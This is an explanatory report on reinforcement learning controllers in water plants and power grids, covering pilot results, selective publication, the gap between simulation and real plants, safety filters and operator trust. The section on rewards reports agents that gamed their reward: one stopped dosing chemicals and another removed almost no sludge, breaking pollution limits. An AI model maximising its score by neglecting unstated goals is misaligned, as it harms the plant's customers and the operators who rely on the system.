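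Liu's thesis gives the detailed record of agents controlling the pilot. One agent learned to stop dosing altogether in winter, and a later one showed no clear gain. Liu also reports an ordinary software bug that made the first version write its commands to the maximum-dose setting instead of the dose setting. The pump delivered 10 millilitres a minute multiplied by the ratio of the dose setting to the maximum. With a dose setting of 5, raising the maximum from 10 to 20 would therefore have cut the flow from 5 to 2.5 millilitres a minute. A simulator with a correctly labelled dose setting would not have exposed this mistake.

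Liu proposed comparing later experiments with either a procedure modelled on the operators' habits or a copy of the main plant's dosing. The project's later public accounts give no result for either baseline. An October 2023 update to Amii's *ISL Adapt* (2021) describes a second team that had built a simulator from the main plant's data and was training RL agents in it. The team's analysis suggested that cleaning the membranes less often could save energy and yield more water without shortening their life. In March 2024, *AI makes a splash in water treatment optimization* (2024), from the project's funder, Alberta Innovates, still described use in the main plant as a hope. The move to the town's supply therefore happened within about 15 months, and none of these accounts describes what checks the software had to pass first.

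### How RLTune works

Two of the university researchers, Martha White and Adam White, co-founded RLCore, which in June 2026 launched RLTune, a product for chemical dosing, pumping and aeration. WaterWorld's *RLCore launches reinforcement learning tool for water system optimization* describes a "warm-up phase" in which the software learns from a year or two of the plant's records, after which it keeps learning from live readings while it runs. RLTune leaves the existing control system in place and changes its settings. For example, it can adjust a dosing rate every five minutes, which no operator has time to do.

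RLCore says the software runs on site at the plant and needs no simulator. Operators set limits on what it may do, can give it more freedom as they come to trust it, and can override it at any time. Ganesh Rao, the chief executive, says they might need to during a big football game, for example, because they know the load on the plant will rise and the agent doesn't anticipate it. The agent doesn't learn directly from overrides, so operators may have to make the same correction again.

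According to the company, live deployments have improved chemical and energy consumption by 15 to 25%. The results for individual sites are less uniform.

### Drayton Valley: chemicals and filters

RLCore's *Drayton Valley Coagulant Dosing Agent* reports chemical costs 13% lower than under operators' dosing in 2025, a saving just below the range the company claims in general. The plant's average response time also fell from 12 hours to one, which RLCore calls a 95% improvement, though the reduction works out to 92%.

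Part of the 13% may come from reducing the operators' safety margin, which a lower fixed dose would also have done. River conditions can also affect the saving, because clear water needs less chemical. A chemical saving can't be judged without water quality data, as Liu's zero-dose agent showed.

The filter trial was better designed. RLCore's *Drayton Valley Backwash Agent* compares two parallel lines of filters, one run by the company's agent and the other serving as a baseline. Both presumably received the same river water at the same time, so a mild season could not explain the difference. Permeability is the number of litres that pass through a square metre of membrane per hour at one bar of pressure. The permeability of the agent's line started 11 units below the baseline and ended 32 above it ten months later. RLCore describes this as a 25% increase but does not give the starting level.

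However, another agent, from ISL, ran the baseline line until September, so for most of the ten months the comparison was between two pieces of software. It doesn't measure the gain over the fixed cleaning schedule that Liu recorded at the main plant. The comparison understates RLCore's gain over that schedule if ISL's agent was better than the schedule, and exaggerates it if the agent was worse. With only one line on each side, a damaged membrane or an extra chemical clean could also have shifted the result.

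RLCore's savings figure is a projection. New membranes cost $3 million about every ten years, so RLCore values one extra year of membrane life at $300,000. Spread over the resulting 11-year life, that is about $27,000 a year.

Alberta Municipalities' *AI Optimizes Drayton Valley's Water Operations* describes the project more cautiously than the company does, as a pilot whose results "indicate" possible gains, including 13% less chemical use and 15% less water wasted in backwashing.

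### Odour control in Edmonton

RLCore's other named site is the Gold Bar wastewater plant in Edmonton, run by the utility EPCOR. Scrubbers there wash hydrogen sulfide, which smells of rotten eggs, out of the air. The agent adjusts the acidity, oxidising strength and flow of the washing liquid as the amount of gas changes. A bad decision could cause a stench but would not contaminate drinking water.

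RLCore's *How Smart Process Automation Cut Wastewater Chemical Costs By $75,000 Annually* reports a saving of roughly 25% at an unnamed plant. Alberta Enterprise Corporation, which backs the venture fund that invested in RLCore, gives 25% for Gold Bar in *Optimizing Efficiency In Water and Wastewater Management* (2025). But RLCore's home page claims a 47% reduction in scrubber chemicals at EPCOR. If $75,000 was 25% of the chemical bill, a 47% cut would have saved $141,000. The two percentages may refer to different chemicals, periods or scrubbers. The home page also links EPCOR's scrubbers to a 14.6% cut in filter backwashing, but this appears to be the Drayton Valley result listed under the wrong site.

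A supplier directory, Water Equipment Registry's *RLCore*, gives a baseline for the scrubbers but no source for it. It lists a median removal efficiency of 90.2% with the agent, against about 81% under standard procedures. If the amount of incoming gas was the same, the amount escaping fell by almost half, from about 19% to 9.8% of the incoming gas. But half of the readings were at or below the median, so these figures do not support RLCore's statement that efficiency settled safely above 90%.

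Managers at both utilities praise the software in RLCore's publicity. Shelley Terry, who is in charge of infrastructure at Drayton Valley, says chemical use is down and there are fewer surprises in the control room. EPCOR's Frank Mannarino says RLCore contributed directly to cost savings. These statements are strong evidence that the software ran and the customers were satisfied, but they give little indication of how large the savings were.

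Amii's *From Research to Reality* reports that the technology is active at three plants in Alberta and British Columbia, with an efficiency gain of 10 to 20% a year. RLCore's founders are Amii fellows, so this is not independent confirmation. National Research Council Canada's *AI Assist* lists a $75,000 grant to RLCore in 2025 to build a controller for the solar panels and batteries at Edmonton's E.L. Smith waterworks, but it gives no result, and it is unclear whether the controller has been used on the equipment.

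### An energy saving that was still a simulation

The figures for Drayton Valley and Gold Bar concern chemicals, wash water and membranes. For electricity, Rao told WaterWorld about a new customer with a power bill of about $250,000 a month. RLCore's simulation predicted a saving of 15 to 20%, or about $37,500 to $50,000 a month, and Rao expected real data within two months. "Even if we save 5%, we are happy," Rao said. A 5% saving would be about $12,500 a month, a quarter to a third of the simulated saving.

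*Understanding the Potential for Reinforcement Learning-Based WRRF Control Optimization* (Croll, Ikuma and colleagues, 2024) gives some idea of what to expect. It tested RL on a public simulation, the standard model of a wastewater plant. An agent that chose only the oxygen setpoint cut total costs by 1.8%, and one that controlled seven settings cut them by 8.1%. A third agent, which also controlled sludge removal, cut costs by 11.5%, but it did so by removing almost no sludge, and the water leaving the plant then broke the pollution limits. These totals include sludge disposal and a charge for pollution, so the percentage saved on electricity alone could be higher. Whether 15 to 20% is realistic depends mostly on how wastefully the customer's blowers and pumps ran before.

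### Xinchang: stopping hydropower to make room for solar

In China, the regional grid company State Grid Zhejiang is testing an RL dispatch agent on a local distribution grid in Xinchang County, according to Xinhua's *State Grid Zhejiang pilots adaptive dispatch system to enhance grid regulation* (2026). On 12 June 2026, temperatures rose and solar output surged. Local generation exceeded local demand, and power began to flow back towards the higher-voltage grid. The agent reportedly ordered hydropower units to stop and changed the "operation mode" of two 35-kilovolt and three 10-kilovolt lines, probably by changing which switches were open, and the reverse flow stopped.

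Xinhua's wording suggests that no one approved these commands, but this is uncertain because similar wording about Jiangsu described calculations. If no one did, this was closed-loop control of both generators and lines, which the grid studies from Jiangsu and the Netherlands never reported. Xinhua does not mention a dispatcher's approval, limits on the agent's commands or a fallback.

A single event also cannot show that learning was necessary, because a fixed rule that stops the hydropower units when reverse flow passes a threshold might have done the same. Judging the agent would require knowing how it chose among units and lines, and what its choices cost over many such days.

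Xinhua gives two results. The first, a solar forecast accuracy of 97.2%, measures the forecasts rather than the decisions. It is also hard to interpret without a definition of accuracy. If the calculation includes 12 hours of night, when solar output is zero and forecasts can be 100% accurate, then 94.4% accuracy during the 12 hours of daylight would be enough to average 97.2%.

The second is a rise of about 32% from a year earlier in the "local renewable energy consumption rate". New batteries, new factories or different weather could each have contributed. The rate can also mislead if it means the share of local renewable output that local customers use. In this invented example, demand stays at 65 megawatts.

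| | Solar, MW | Hydropower, MW | Renewable power used locally, MW | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydropower running | 60 | 20 | 65 | 81% |
| Hydropower stopped | 60 | 0 | 60 | 100% |

Stopping the hydropower raises the rate from 81% to 100%, but local customers use less renewable power than before. Little energy is lost if the water is held behind a dam for use in the evening, but the energy can't be recovered if the water flows past idle turbines.

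### What the reports leave out

Each case lacks several facts that a utility would want before copying it.

| Case | Baseline | Length | Share of time in control | Failures | Independent measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISL Adapt pilot, dosing | None | Short runs, one of about 10 hours | Not given | Described by Liu | None reported |
| Drayton Valley, dosing | Operators' dosing | Not given | Not given | Not given | None reported |
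| Drayton Valley, filters | Parallel line, partly under another agent | 10 months | Not given | Not given | None reported |
| Gold Bar, scrubbers | Standard procedures | Under 12 months | Not given | Not given | None reported |
| Xinchang | Previous year | Not given | Not given | Not given | None reported |

The share of time an agent is in control matters most where operators can override it. Suppose both the agent and the operators would use 10 milligrams of coagulant per litre in clear water and 30 in cloudy water. If the operators take over whenever the river turns cloudy, the agent's average dose is 10 and theirs is 30. The agent then appears to use two thirds less chemical, although both would have chosen the same doses in the same conditions. A fair comparison must count the hours after an override as part of the agent's record, as the Darmstadt team did with its fallback.

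### How selective publication distorts the record

A supplier chooses which customers to write about, and that choice alone can inflate the apparent saving, even if every published figure is an honest report of what the utility measured. Suppose that many utilities try an agent and that the measured savings follow a normal distribution with an average of 5% and a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. If only savings above 10% become case studies, about 27% of the trials are published, and their average saving is about 15%, three times the true average.

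The savings a new customer can expect depend on why results vary. If the variation reflects real differences between plants, the published savings are correct for those plants, and similar plants can expect similar savings. If it comes from weather, river conditions and short trials, even the successful customers have probably saved less than they think. Readers cannot tell which explanation is right from case studies that give no trial length or range of uncertainty.

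The same selection can happen within a single site, because a plant produces dozens of measurements and a company can lead with whichever improved most. Gold Bar's 25% and 47% may both be accurate, but a reader who sees only the larger figure will expect too much.

Failed deployments are rarely published, which makes RL look more reliable than it is. Liu's experience is public because a student had to write a thesis and had room in it to describe a wrong setpoint and a run in which the agent learned nothing. A company has no such reason to describe an agent that a customer switched off, and a utility may not want to publicize the money it spent.

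Working systems can go unreported too, which makes RL look rarer than it is. Suppliers gain little from explaining their methods to competitors, and plant staff are seldom paid to write papers. Papers can also lag behind deployments, as they did for RLCore's founders. The company announced live deployments in June 2026. Two months later, Coblin and colleagues, who include both Whites, published their study of the pilot filtration unit, in which the agent only made predictions. The team presented this as a first step before control. Someone who read only the research papers would conclude that the Alberta group had not gone much beyond forecasting.

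More utilities could be using RL through software that many already own. Patel, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Revolutionizing Water Management*, describe how Autodesk and Innovyze built RL into Innovyze's products for water networks, combining it with an established method to limit the risk. A utility could use such a feature to plan its pumping without announcing an RL project. The public record therefore doesn't show how many utilities have tried RL or how many still use it, so nobody outside these companies can work out a success rate.

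## Technical reasons why simulated gains shrink

Utilities share most of their technical problems with other users of RL. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020) listed nine obstacles to using RL outside a simulator: scarce data, delays, large numbers of sensors and actions, limits the agent must respect, hidden or changing conditions, conflicting goals, the need for fast decisions, learning from logs, and explaining decisions to operators. The study reproduced all but the last on simulated machines, including a cart that swings a pole upright and a walking humanoid, and measured how much the performance of two leading algorithms fell.

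Schlegel, White, Farrokhabadi and Taylor applied the list to power grids in *Towards understanding the challenges of applying reinforcement learning to the power grid* (2025). Lademann and colleagues drew on both papers when they analysed the Darmstadt heating network, and they cite the grid study on an important difference, that heating systems respond more slowly than power grids. A heating controller may have an hour to correct an error, while a comparable error on a grid would trip a power line within minutes.

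Most teams train in a simulator because data is scarce. In *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Zhou, Tavallaie and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to play video games on real hardware, with a camera and a keyboard. The agent reached about half of human performance after 10 million steps. At one decision every three minutes, the rate at Darmstadt, 10 million steps would take 57 years.

Two of the nine obstacles seem to matter less in utilities. One is computation time, since trained networks produce an output in milliseconds and most utility agents act only every few minutes. The other is large numbers of sensors, which may do less harm than expected. When Dulac-Arnold and colleagues added meaningless random readings to the inputs, the agents still reached their best performance on three of the four machines, though some learned more slowly.

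### A tank that loses too little heat

A simulator can contain a wrong number, such as a tank's rate of heat loss, or leave out a process. Training then magnifies the error, because it favours ways of running the plant whose cost the simulator underestimates.

Suppose a network has to deliver heat at 6 p.m., when producing it costs €60 per megawatt-hour (MWh). It could instead produce the heat at 2 p.m. for €50 or at 6 a.m. for €45, and keep it in a tank. The simulated tank loses 0.5% of its heat an hour, but the real one loses 3%. All the figures are invented. If the hourly loss rate is λ and the heat stays in the tank for h hours, then

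cost per MWh delivered = production cost × exp(λh)

| Heat produced at | Hours stored | Cost in the simulator | Cost on the real network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 p.m. | 0 | €60.00 | €60.00 |
| 2 p.m. | 4 | €51.01 | €56.37 |
| 6 a.m. | 12 | €47.78 | €64.50 |

An agent trained in this simulator produces the heat at 6 a.m. If the existing rules produce it at 6 p.m., the agent saves €12.22 per MWh in simulation but loses €4.50 per MWh on the real network, a gap of €16.72. Producing the heat at 2 p.m. would have saved €3.63 per MWh on the real network.

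Comparing the simulator with the plant's records would not have revealed the error, because the old rules never stored heat and their simulated and real costs therefore agree exactly. Something similar may have happened with the storage tank at Darmstadt. In the example, engineers could easily find the error by filling the tank, leaving it overnight and measuring how far it cools. In general, they can run the trained policy in the simulator, note where it departs from past practice, and check the simulator against the plant under those conditions.

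An error in a simulator does little harm if correcting it would not change the best action. If the real tank lost 1% an hour, twice the simulated rate, producing heat at 6 a.m. would still be cheapest, at €50.74. This may be why ISO New England's voltage agents worked well even when line impedances were wrong by up to 20%.

### Training on many versions of the simulator

Domain randomisation changes the simulator's uncertain parameters at the start of each training episode, so that the policy cannot depend on any one value. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) uses a simple form, drawing each parameter at random from a range around its best estimate. *Generalizing HVAC Control With Domain Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the method to building heating, randomising 25 parameters that describe the building,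 its heat pump and the local PID controller.

In the tank example, suppose the agent trains equally often on hourly loss rates of 0.5%, 1.75% and 3%, without knowing which one applies. Its average cost is €55.93 if it produces heat at 6 a.m. and €53.67 at 2 p.m. It therefore chooses 2 p.m. and saves €3.63 on the real network instead of losing €4.50. But if the real tank had lost only 0.5% an hour, this cautious policy would have cost €3.23 more per MWh than the one trained on the correct simulator.

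The range also has to include the true loss rate. An agent trained on loss rates between 0.5% and 1% would still choose 6 a.m. and lose money. Very wide ranges also cause problems, especially if the agent trains for the worst case instead of the average. With rates of up to 6%, heat produced at 2 p.m. could cost as much as €63.56, so an agent trained for the worst case would never use the tank. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues note that worst-case methods tend to be too conservative, and they found that wider ranges slowed learning.

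One way to reduce this drawback is to give the agent a memory, so that it can estimate the heat-loss rate from how fast the tank cooled yesterday and act accordingly. Another is to adjust the ranges until simulated runs match real ones. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) describes a method called SimOpt that does this.

Most of the evidence that randomisation works comes from robots. It helped a robot hand handle a real Rubik's Cube, but it was not enough for a four-legged robot. Engineers first had to improve their model of that robot's actuators and then randomise only what remained uncertain. There is little evidence from utilities. The earlier trials at the Darmstadt factory used this kind of training, but they tested stability rather than how much of a simulated saving randomisation preserves.

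Mathematical guarantees are also limited. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* reports that all known bounds on the gap assume a finite number of possible actions. Darmstadt's 81 combinations meet that condition, but a continuously adjustable voltage does not.

### Hidden states and faulty sensors

Three thermometers can also give only a rough estimate of the heat in a storage tank. For example, a 10-cubic-metre tank might hold a layer of water at 70 °C above water at 40 °C, with one thermometer in the middle of each third. If the top thermometer reads 70 °C and the other two read 40 °C, the hot layer could fill anything from a sixth to a half of the tank. The stored heat, measured relative to a tank entirely at 40 °C, could then be anywhere from about 58 to 174 kilowatt-hours.

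During training, the agent learns from the simulated tank how much heat usually goes with each set of readings. If the layers mix more in the real tank, the same readings correspond to a different amount of heat, and the tank may run out of hot water earlier than expected. Adding sensors is the most direct remedy. Six evenly spaced thermometers would narrow the uncertainty from a third of the tank to a sixth.

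Faulty sensors cause further errors. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues simulated sensors that froze at their last value and sensors that dropped out and sent a default value. Both faults significantly reduced performance, even though the agents had encountered them throughout training. An agent trained only on perfect readings would probably do worse. Utilities can expect faulty readings routinely, like those from the dirty sensors at Drayton Valley.

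Software can compensate for some missing information by using earlier readings, as Janjua and colleagues did with running averages. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues cite a game-playing agent with a memory in its neural network that did as well from one image at a time as an agent that received several. That is encouraging, but the result comes from a game with fixed rules. In a utility, the relationship between a sensor's reading and the true value changes as the sensor gets dirty.

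On grids, the control centre usually has good information about the whole network. Hidden information becomes a bigger problem when several agents each control part of the network. *MARL2Grid-TR*, a benchmark developed with grid operators, tests this arrangement, and current methods do not handle it well.

### Delays and unknown local controls

Some delays come from the process itself. At Drayton Valley, a change in chemical dose took 30 minutes to reach the filtered water. Other delays come from the equipment between the agent and the process. In Grenoble, the supplier's controls changed pump speeds gradually. If the simulator leaves out such a delay, the agent is trained on immediate responses. In deployment, it may then repeat a command that has not yet taken effect, and overshoot.

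Dulac-Arnold and colleagues delayed actions and sensor readings by up to 20 steps, and performance fell as the delay grew. Delayed rewards did much less harm, with a significant drop only at around 100 steps. For a utility, this suggests that late information about the plant is more damaging than late information about costs. However, the tests used simulated machines that can fall over, and a heating network is far more stable.

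The usual remedy for delayed effects is to include in the agent's inputs the recent actions that have yet to take effect. This gets harder as the delay spans more decision steps. Liu's dosing agent would have needed 600 earlier doses as inputs at its original decision interval, but only ten after Liu lengthened the interval.

Unknown local controls are harder to deal with because there may be nobody who can describe them. Lademann and colleagues report that manufacturers often don't provide details of a component's control logic. An engineer can send test commands to the equipment and record the response, much as the robot builders did to improve their actuator model. Varying the settings of the simulated local controller, as in the building-heating study with 25 random numbers, covers errors in those settings but not control rules missing from the simulator.

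On a grid, such an omission could be dangerous. Zhou, Tavallaie and colleagues give the hypothetical example of an agent that hasn't learned how long real breakers take to open and close, and could cause a short circuit by switching several in quick succession. A fixed rule that blocks unsafe switching sequences protects against this better than more training does.

### Actions that are too coarse or too free

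An agent with few actions to choose from learns faster but has less room to correct for errors in the simulator. Suppose an agent can set a boiler only to 1 or 2 megawatts. If the network needs 1 megawatt in the simulator but 1.05 in reality, the agent has to let the water cool or keep switching to the higher setting. A conventional controller would turn the boiler up by 5%.

Allowing the agent too many actions slows learning and lets it run the plant in ways nobody has checked. For the 36-substation grids in RL2Grid, Marchesini and colleagues offer lists of 50, 302, 1,829, 11,071 or all 66,978 layout actions. The lists favour actions that usually keep the grid running, so a short one may lack the unusual action that a particular emergency requires.

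Lademann and colleagues describe the same trade-off in heating. An agent restricted to choices that resemble the existing rules learns more easily but has less room to improve on those rules. They add that nobody can tell in advance which set of actions will work best.

One promising compromise is to leave some decisions to controllers that already work. In the building-heating study, the agent adjusts the thermostat's setpoint instead of running the heating plant directly. Its researchers argue that heating systems behave more alike across buildings when a thermostat controls them. In the commercial cooling trials, fixed rules chose the number of chillers and RL chose the remaining settings. Those trials saved energy, but they did not include an unrestricted agent, so the benefit of the restriction remains unmeasured.

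### Rewards that misprice reliability and wear

If the reward leaves out something the utility cares about, the agent can raise its score by sacrificing it. Liu's first dosing agent stopped using the chemical, and an agent in Croll and colleagues' wastewater study removed almost no sludge. Much of a gain made this way disappears once the evaluation includes what the reward left out. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues observe that system owners often don't know exactly what they want to optimise, and discover further requirements only after an agent has neglected them.

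Even a complete reward can be sensitive to small errors in the simulator. Suppose that letting the water cool by one degree saves €3.20 an hour in the simulator but only €2.80 on the plant, and that the penalty is €3 per degree per hour. The agent lets the water cool as far as it can because each degree brings a net gain of 20 cents an hour in simulation, but on the plant this loses 20 cents an hour per degree.

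A penalty that grows with the square of the shortfall is less sensitive. If each degree saves s and the penalty is wd², the best shortfall is

d = s / (2w)

With w = 1.5, this gives 1.07 °C for the simulated saving and 0.93 °C for the real one, so the policy trained in the simulator is almost right for the plant.

The cost of wear is hard to estimate because it appears years later. The reward in RL2Grid penalizes changes in generator output and energy losses but not switching, and Marchesini and colleagues found that successful agents actively changed the grid's layout. They also note that engineers disagree about how often equipment can switch without damage. A breaker that withstands 30,000 operations would reach that number in about ten months if it switched every 15 minutes.

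Some algorithms replace fixed weights with penalties that rise while the agent breaks a limit. In PowerZooJax, this removed most overloads but more than doubled the cost of the schedule, and in RL2Grid a similar method failed. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues recommend reporting each component of the reward separately. This won't improve the policy, but it lets a utility see which objectives the agent sacrificed for a higher total reward.

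### Seasons, ageing equipment and new tariffs

Agents learn to control a plant as it was during training, but pipes, prices and rivers change. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues trained agents on a machine with fixed properties, then changed one property at a time, such as friction or the length of a leg. In many cases the policy failed completely. Utilities change more slowly, so performance is more likely to decline gradually than to collapse suddenly, and a gradual decline may be harder to notice.

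A policy that works well under one tariff can lose money as soon as the tariff changes. Suppose an engine burns 3 MWh of gas to produce 1 MWh of electricity and 1.7 MWh of heat. A boiler needs 1.8 MWh of gas for the same heat, so the electricity takes an extra 1.2 MWh of gas. If gas costs €40 per MWh, running the engine is profitable when electricity is worth more than €48 per MWh. If gas rises to €60, the threshold rises to €72. A policy that still runs the engine when electricity is worth €60 then loses €12 on every MWh of electricity.

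The agent can adapt if the gas price is one of its inputs and the training covered prices that high. Otherwise someone has to retrain it. Lademann and colleagues warn that new equipment and gradual losses of efficiency can also require updating the simulator and training the agent further, which usually includes searching again for the right training settings. A utility should count this recurring work against the saving.

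The alternative is an agent that keeps learning on the plant. Continued learning clearly improved the forecasts at Drayton Valley, but the commercial cooling trial could not establish that it also improves control. Such an agent can learn from a broken sensor's readings, and the utility can never be sure that the policy it tested last month is still running.

### Emergencies missing from training

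Suppose a new policy saves €100 a day but leaves the network unable to cope with a fault that happens about once in 50 years and costs €1 million. Averaged over time, the fault costs about €55 a day, so the real saving is about €45 a day. But there is about a 90% chance that 2,000 days of simulated training will include no such fault. In that case, the simulated saving is €100 a day, and the agent receives no penalty for taking the risk.

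In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, Malik (2026) tested how an agent trained with PPO handled an unfamiliar fault on a 14-substation grid in the Grid2Op simulator. The agent survived an average of 164 out of 200 steps under normal conditions. When Malik forced a line out of service, the agent survived an average of only 50 steps, and the average peak load on the most heavily loaded line rose from 92% to 121% of its limit.

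Engineers can add more faults to the training, as Grid2Op does with random line failures, but the agent may then become too cautious. If the fault in the example occurred every 50 days instead of every 50 years, its average cost would appear to be €20,000 a day, and the agent would give up almost any saving to avoid it. For the agent to learn the right trade-off, engineers have to reduce the penalty for each fault by the same factor as they increase its frequency.

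*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies for Power Grid Operations*, by Marzari, Leofante and Marchesini, describes a more selective method. Their program records situations in which the agent makes an unsafe choice and starts some later training episodes from them. The share of such episodes falls to zero during training. On a simulated grid with six substations, agents trained this way earned higher rewards and pushed lines above 95% of capacity less often. But the method can only revisit emergencies that the simulator has already produced, and the team has not shown that it works on a grid of realistic size.

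The agent can also maximise the average of its worst results, for example the worst 5%, instead of the average of all results. Even this might not be enough in the example, because a fault that occurs once in 50 years affects far fewer than 5% of days.

### Checking actions before they reach the equipment

The fallback at Darmstadt takes over after a temperature crosses its limit. A safety filter, or shield, acts earlier by predicting the effect of each proposed action and blocking or replacing any that would break a limit.

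Malik added such a filter to the agents in Grid2Op. The filter simulated the next step and replaced the proposed action with doing nothing if any line would exceed 98% of its limit. Malik also tested a two-level design, in which one policy proposes a general change to the grid's layout and a lower layer checks and carries out the change. The table gives averages over 20 runs with a forced line outage.

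| Controller | Steps survived, out of 200 | Peak line load | Blocked actions per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO alone | 50 | 121% | 0 |
| PPO with filter | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Two-level policy with filter | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

The filter tripled the survival time of the simple agent. But Malik describes safety as an "invariant" that holds however good the policy is, and a peak load of 114% contradicts this. After an outage, doing nothing can also be unsafe, so blocking a bad action does not guarantee a good outcome. The two-level policy hardly used the filter, and the outage test did not include that policy without the filter, so it is unclear how much the filter contributed.

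Malik then tried the controllers on a larger grid with 59 lines, without retraining. All of them survived the full 200 steps, including PPO without a filter, so this test cannot show that filtering improves survival. The two-level policy peaked at 98% without a filter and 87% with one, just one point better than the 88% PPO reached without a filter. The filter blocked an average of 12.4 of the two-level policy's actions per run.

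Filtering did not reduce performance in normal conditions on the small grid. The simple agent's average reward rose from 1,820 to 2,412, partly because it survived longer. An agent taking random actions with a filter survived only 102 steps, so the filter still needed a competent policy. Malik does not report operating costs, which a grid operator would need to judge what the extra safety costs.

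The filter also made its predictions with the same simulator that decided the outcome, an advantage it would lose on a real grid. Filtering reduces the system's dependence on the policy but not on the model. If predicted loads can be wrong by 5 percentage points, a filter has to block any action predicted to load a line above 95% of its limit. Some of the network's capacity then goes unused, and the operator may have to pay generators to change their output instead.

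Malik acknowledges that looking only one step ahead can miss overloads that develop later. The same problem arises in heating. Suppose a tank must stay at or above 45 °C, it cools by half a degree every three minutes, and the boiler takes 15 minutes to start delivering heat. A filter that checks only three minutes ahead lets the boiler stay off until the tank reaches 45 °C, and the water then cools to 42.5 °C before heat arrives. To prevent this, the filter has to start the boiler at 47.5 °C, which will waste gas on some evenings because demand was about to fall anyway.

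A filter can also hide a poor policy. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues warn that an agent trained without regard to the limits may come to rely on the safety system. At Darmstadt, the penalty for ending a training episode early discouraged this reliance. Jin's (2025) survey of safe RL, *Reinforcement Learning Meets the Power Grid*, covers filters with formal guarantees but lists large power systems and uncertainty among the remaining problems.

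### Would model predictive control have the same problems?

Most of these problems affect model predictive control (MPC) too. An MPC controller given the simulator's heat loss of 0.5% an hour would also fill the tank at 6 a.m. on its first day. It also needs an estimate of the heat in the tank, an allowance for delays and a penalty for each degree below target. *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites an example in which researchers used RL on a robot to compensate for errors in an MPC controller's model.

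An engineer who finds the tank colder than predicted on the second day can change the heat-loss rate in the MPC model from 0.5% to 3%, and the next plan will produce the heat at 2 p.m. An RL policy has no loss rate to edit, so unless it has trained on varied loss rates and can infer which one applies, someone has to correct the simulator, then retrain and retest the agent. The same applies when a tariff changes or a line is out of service for repairs.

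MPC also searches for a plan that respects every limit in its model, and its software can report when no such plan exists. An RL agent, by contrast, may violate a limit if the reward is high enough. In an unusual situation, MPC calculates a new plan from the present state, though its model may be inaccurate there. An RL agent's neural network relies on what it learned in other situations, and there may be no sign when its output is wrong.

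Some difficulties come from the learning process, including risky exploration and the overestimates that result from training on logs. Training runs with different random seeds can also produce policies of different quality. MPC with a short planning horizon also misses long-term effects, but lengthening the horizon mainly adds computing time, whereas raising an RL agent's discount factor makes learning harder.

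RL has an advantage when the model is uncertain, because training can cover thousands of possible versions of a plant in advance, whereas an ordinary MPC controller plans with one. This advantage is greatest where nobody knows which version is right and a full optimisation would take too long to repeat every few minutes.

The two approaches can also work together. In residual RL, a conventional controller chooses an action and a learned policy adds a correction:

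action = conventional action + learned correction

The powertrain study cites a blimp that flew with a PID controller and a learned correction, trained in simulation with random wind and buoyancy. In a heating network, engineers could use a similar design and let the policy change the conventional flow temperature by at most 2 °C. This would limit the harm from a bad decision, but it would also limit the gain. If the best temperature were 6 °C below the conventional choice, the policy could make only a third of the change.

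## Operators, security and regulation

Operators may not use a controller even when it works well. Swissgrid, which runs Switzerland's high-voltage grid, built a program to help its operators balance generation and consumption, but they hardly used it. In 2025 the company let a later version act without their prior approval.

### Swissgrid: from unused advice to automatic control

When generation or consumption differs from the schedule, Swissgrid covers the gap with control energy, which suppliers offer at a price. Operators have to judge how large the imbalance will become and choose the cheapest offers in time. They have the necessary data, but on a busy day they often can't analyse all of it.

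Swissgrid's program for activating control energy grew out of several master's theses, according to Steiner's *Artificial intelligence in grid operations*, Swissgrid's own account of the project. Operators who had activated control energy for decades doubted that a machine could do it better, and using the prototype took a lot of time. Swissgrid increased the program's use by bringing in interns to help in the control centre until an automatic version was ready. That version went into service between January and May 2025. It forecasts how much control energy the grid will need, selects the cheapest offers and activates them, while operators regularly check the results.

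Steiner calls the program AI but names no algorithm and gives no figures for savings or errors. The description would also fit a forecast combined with a rule for choosing the cheapest offers, so the case is not evidence for RL. The history does suggest that the prototype failed partly because it was advisory, since reading advice takes time. If a recommendation arrives every five minutes and an operator needs 30 seconds to check it, checking takes 2.4 hours a day. At one decision every three minutes, the rate at Darmstadt, checking would take four hours.

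Automatic control was probably also easier to accept here than it would be for switching power lines. A badly chosen offer mainly costs money, and operators can correct an imbalance by activating more control energy.

### Eight operators try GridOptions

TenneT's GridOptions, which suggests grid layouts for the next day, takes little of its users' time because they consult it once in the evening. Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, tested it with all eight of its users, who are senior operators.

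Eight operators each worked through 11 small tasks in the control room, and the team noted whether they succeeded alone, with help or failed to complete each task. Nobody failed a task. Four needed no help, two asked a question about the substation drawings, and two needed help more often. All eight also answered a questionnaire about trust. Three later used the program freely on broader tasks and rated its usability and the workload.

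| Measure | Score out of 100 | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 90 | 8 |
| Trust | 69.2 | 8 |
| Usability | 91.7 | 3 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 0 | 3 |

The task score is solid evidence that TenneT's operators can use the program, since it covers every user. The usability and workload scores are much weaker evidence because they come from three people, two of whom the team picked because they had done especially well on the tasks. Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge that a more stressful situation might have given different results. Some of the researchers work for TenneT, so the company was partly evaluating its own product.

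The trust score mostly reflects attitudes to AI tools in general. The operators had little experience with such tools and were neutral about relying on them, but they thought AI could help with their work. A higher score would not necessarily be better. Operators should trust good plans and reject bad ones, and the study contained no bad plans, as Viebahn and colleagues point out. So the study can't show whether an operator would notice a mistake. Some operators skipped the last step, looking at the exact switching actions, because they already knew them. This saves time when the plan is good, but that step may be the last chance to spot an error.

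This would be easy to test, but it would be hard to get a conclusive result from so few users. Suppose each of the eight operators saw five deliberately flawed plans and they rejected all 40. If their decisions were independent, they could still accept as many as 7% of flawed plans in the long run, because operators with that error rate would reject all 40 about 5% of the time (0.93⁴⁰). TenneT would need to repeat the test over several years, or share it with other grid operators, to learn much about rare mistakes.

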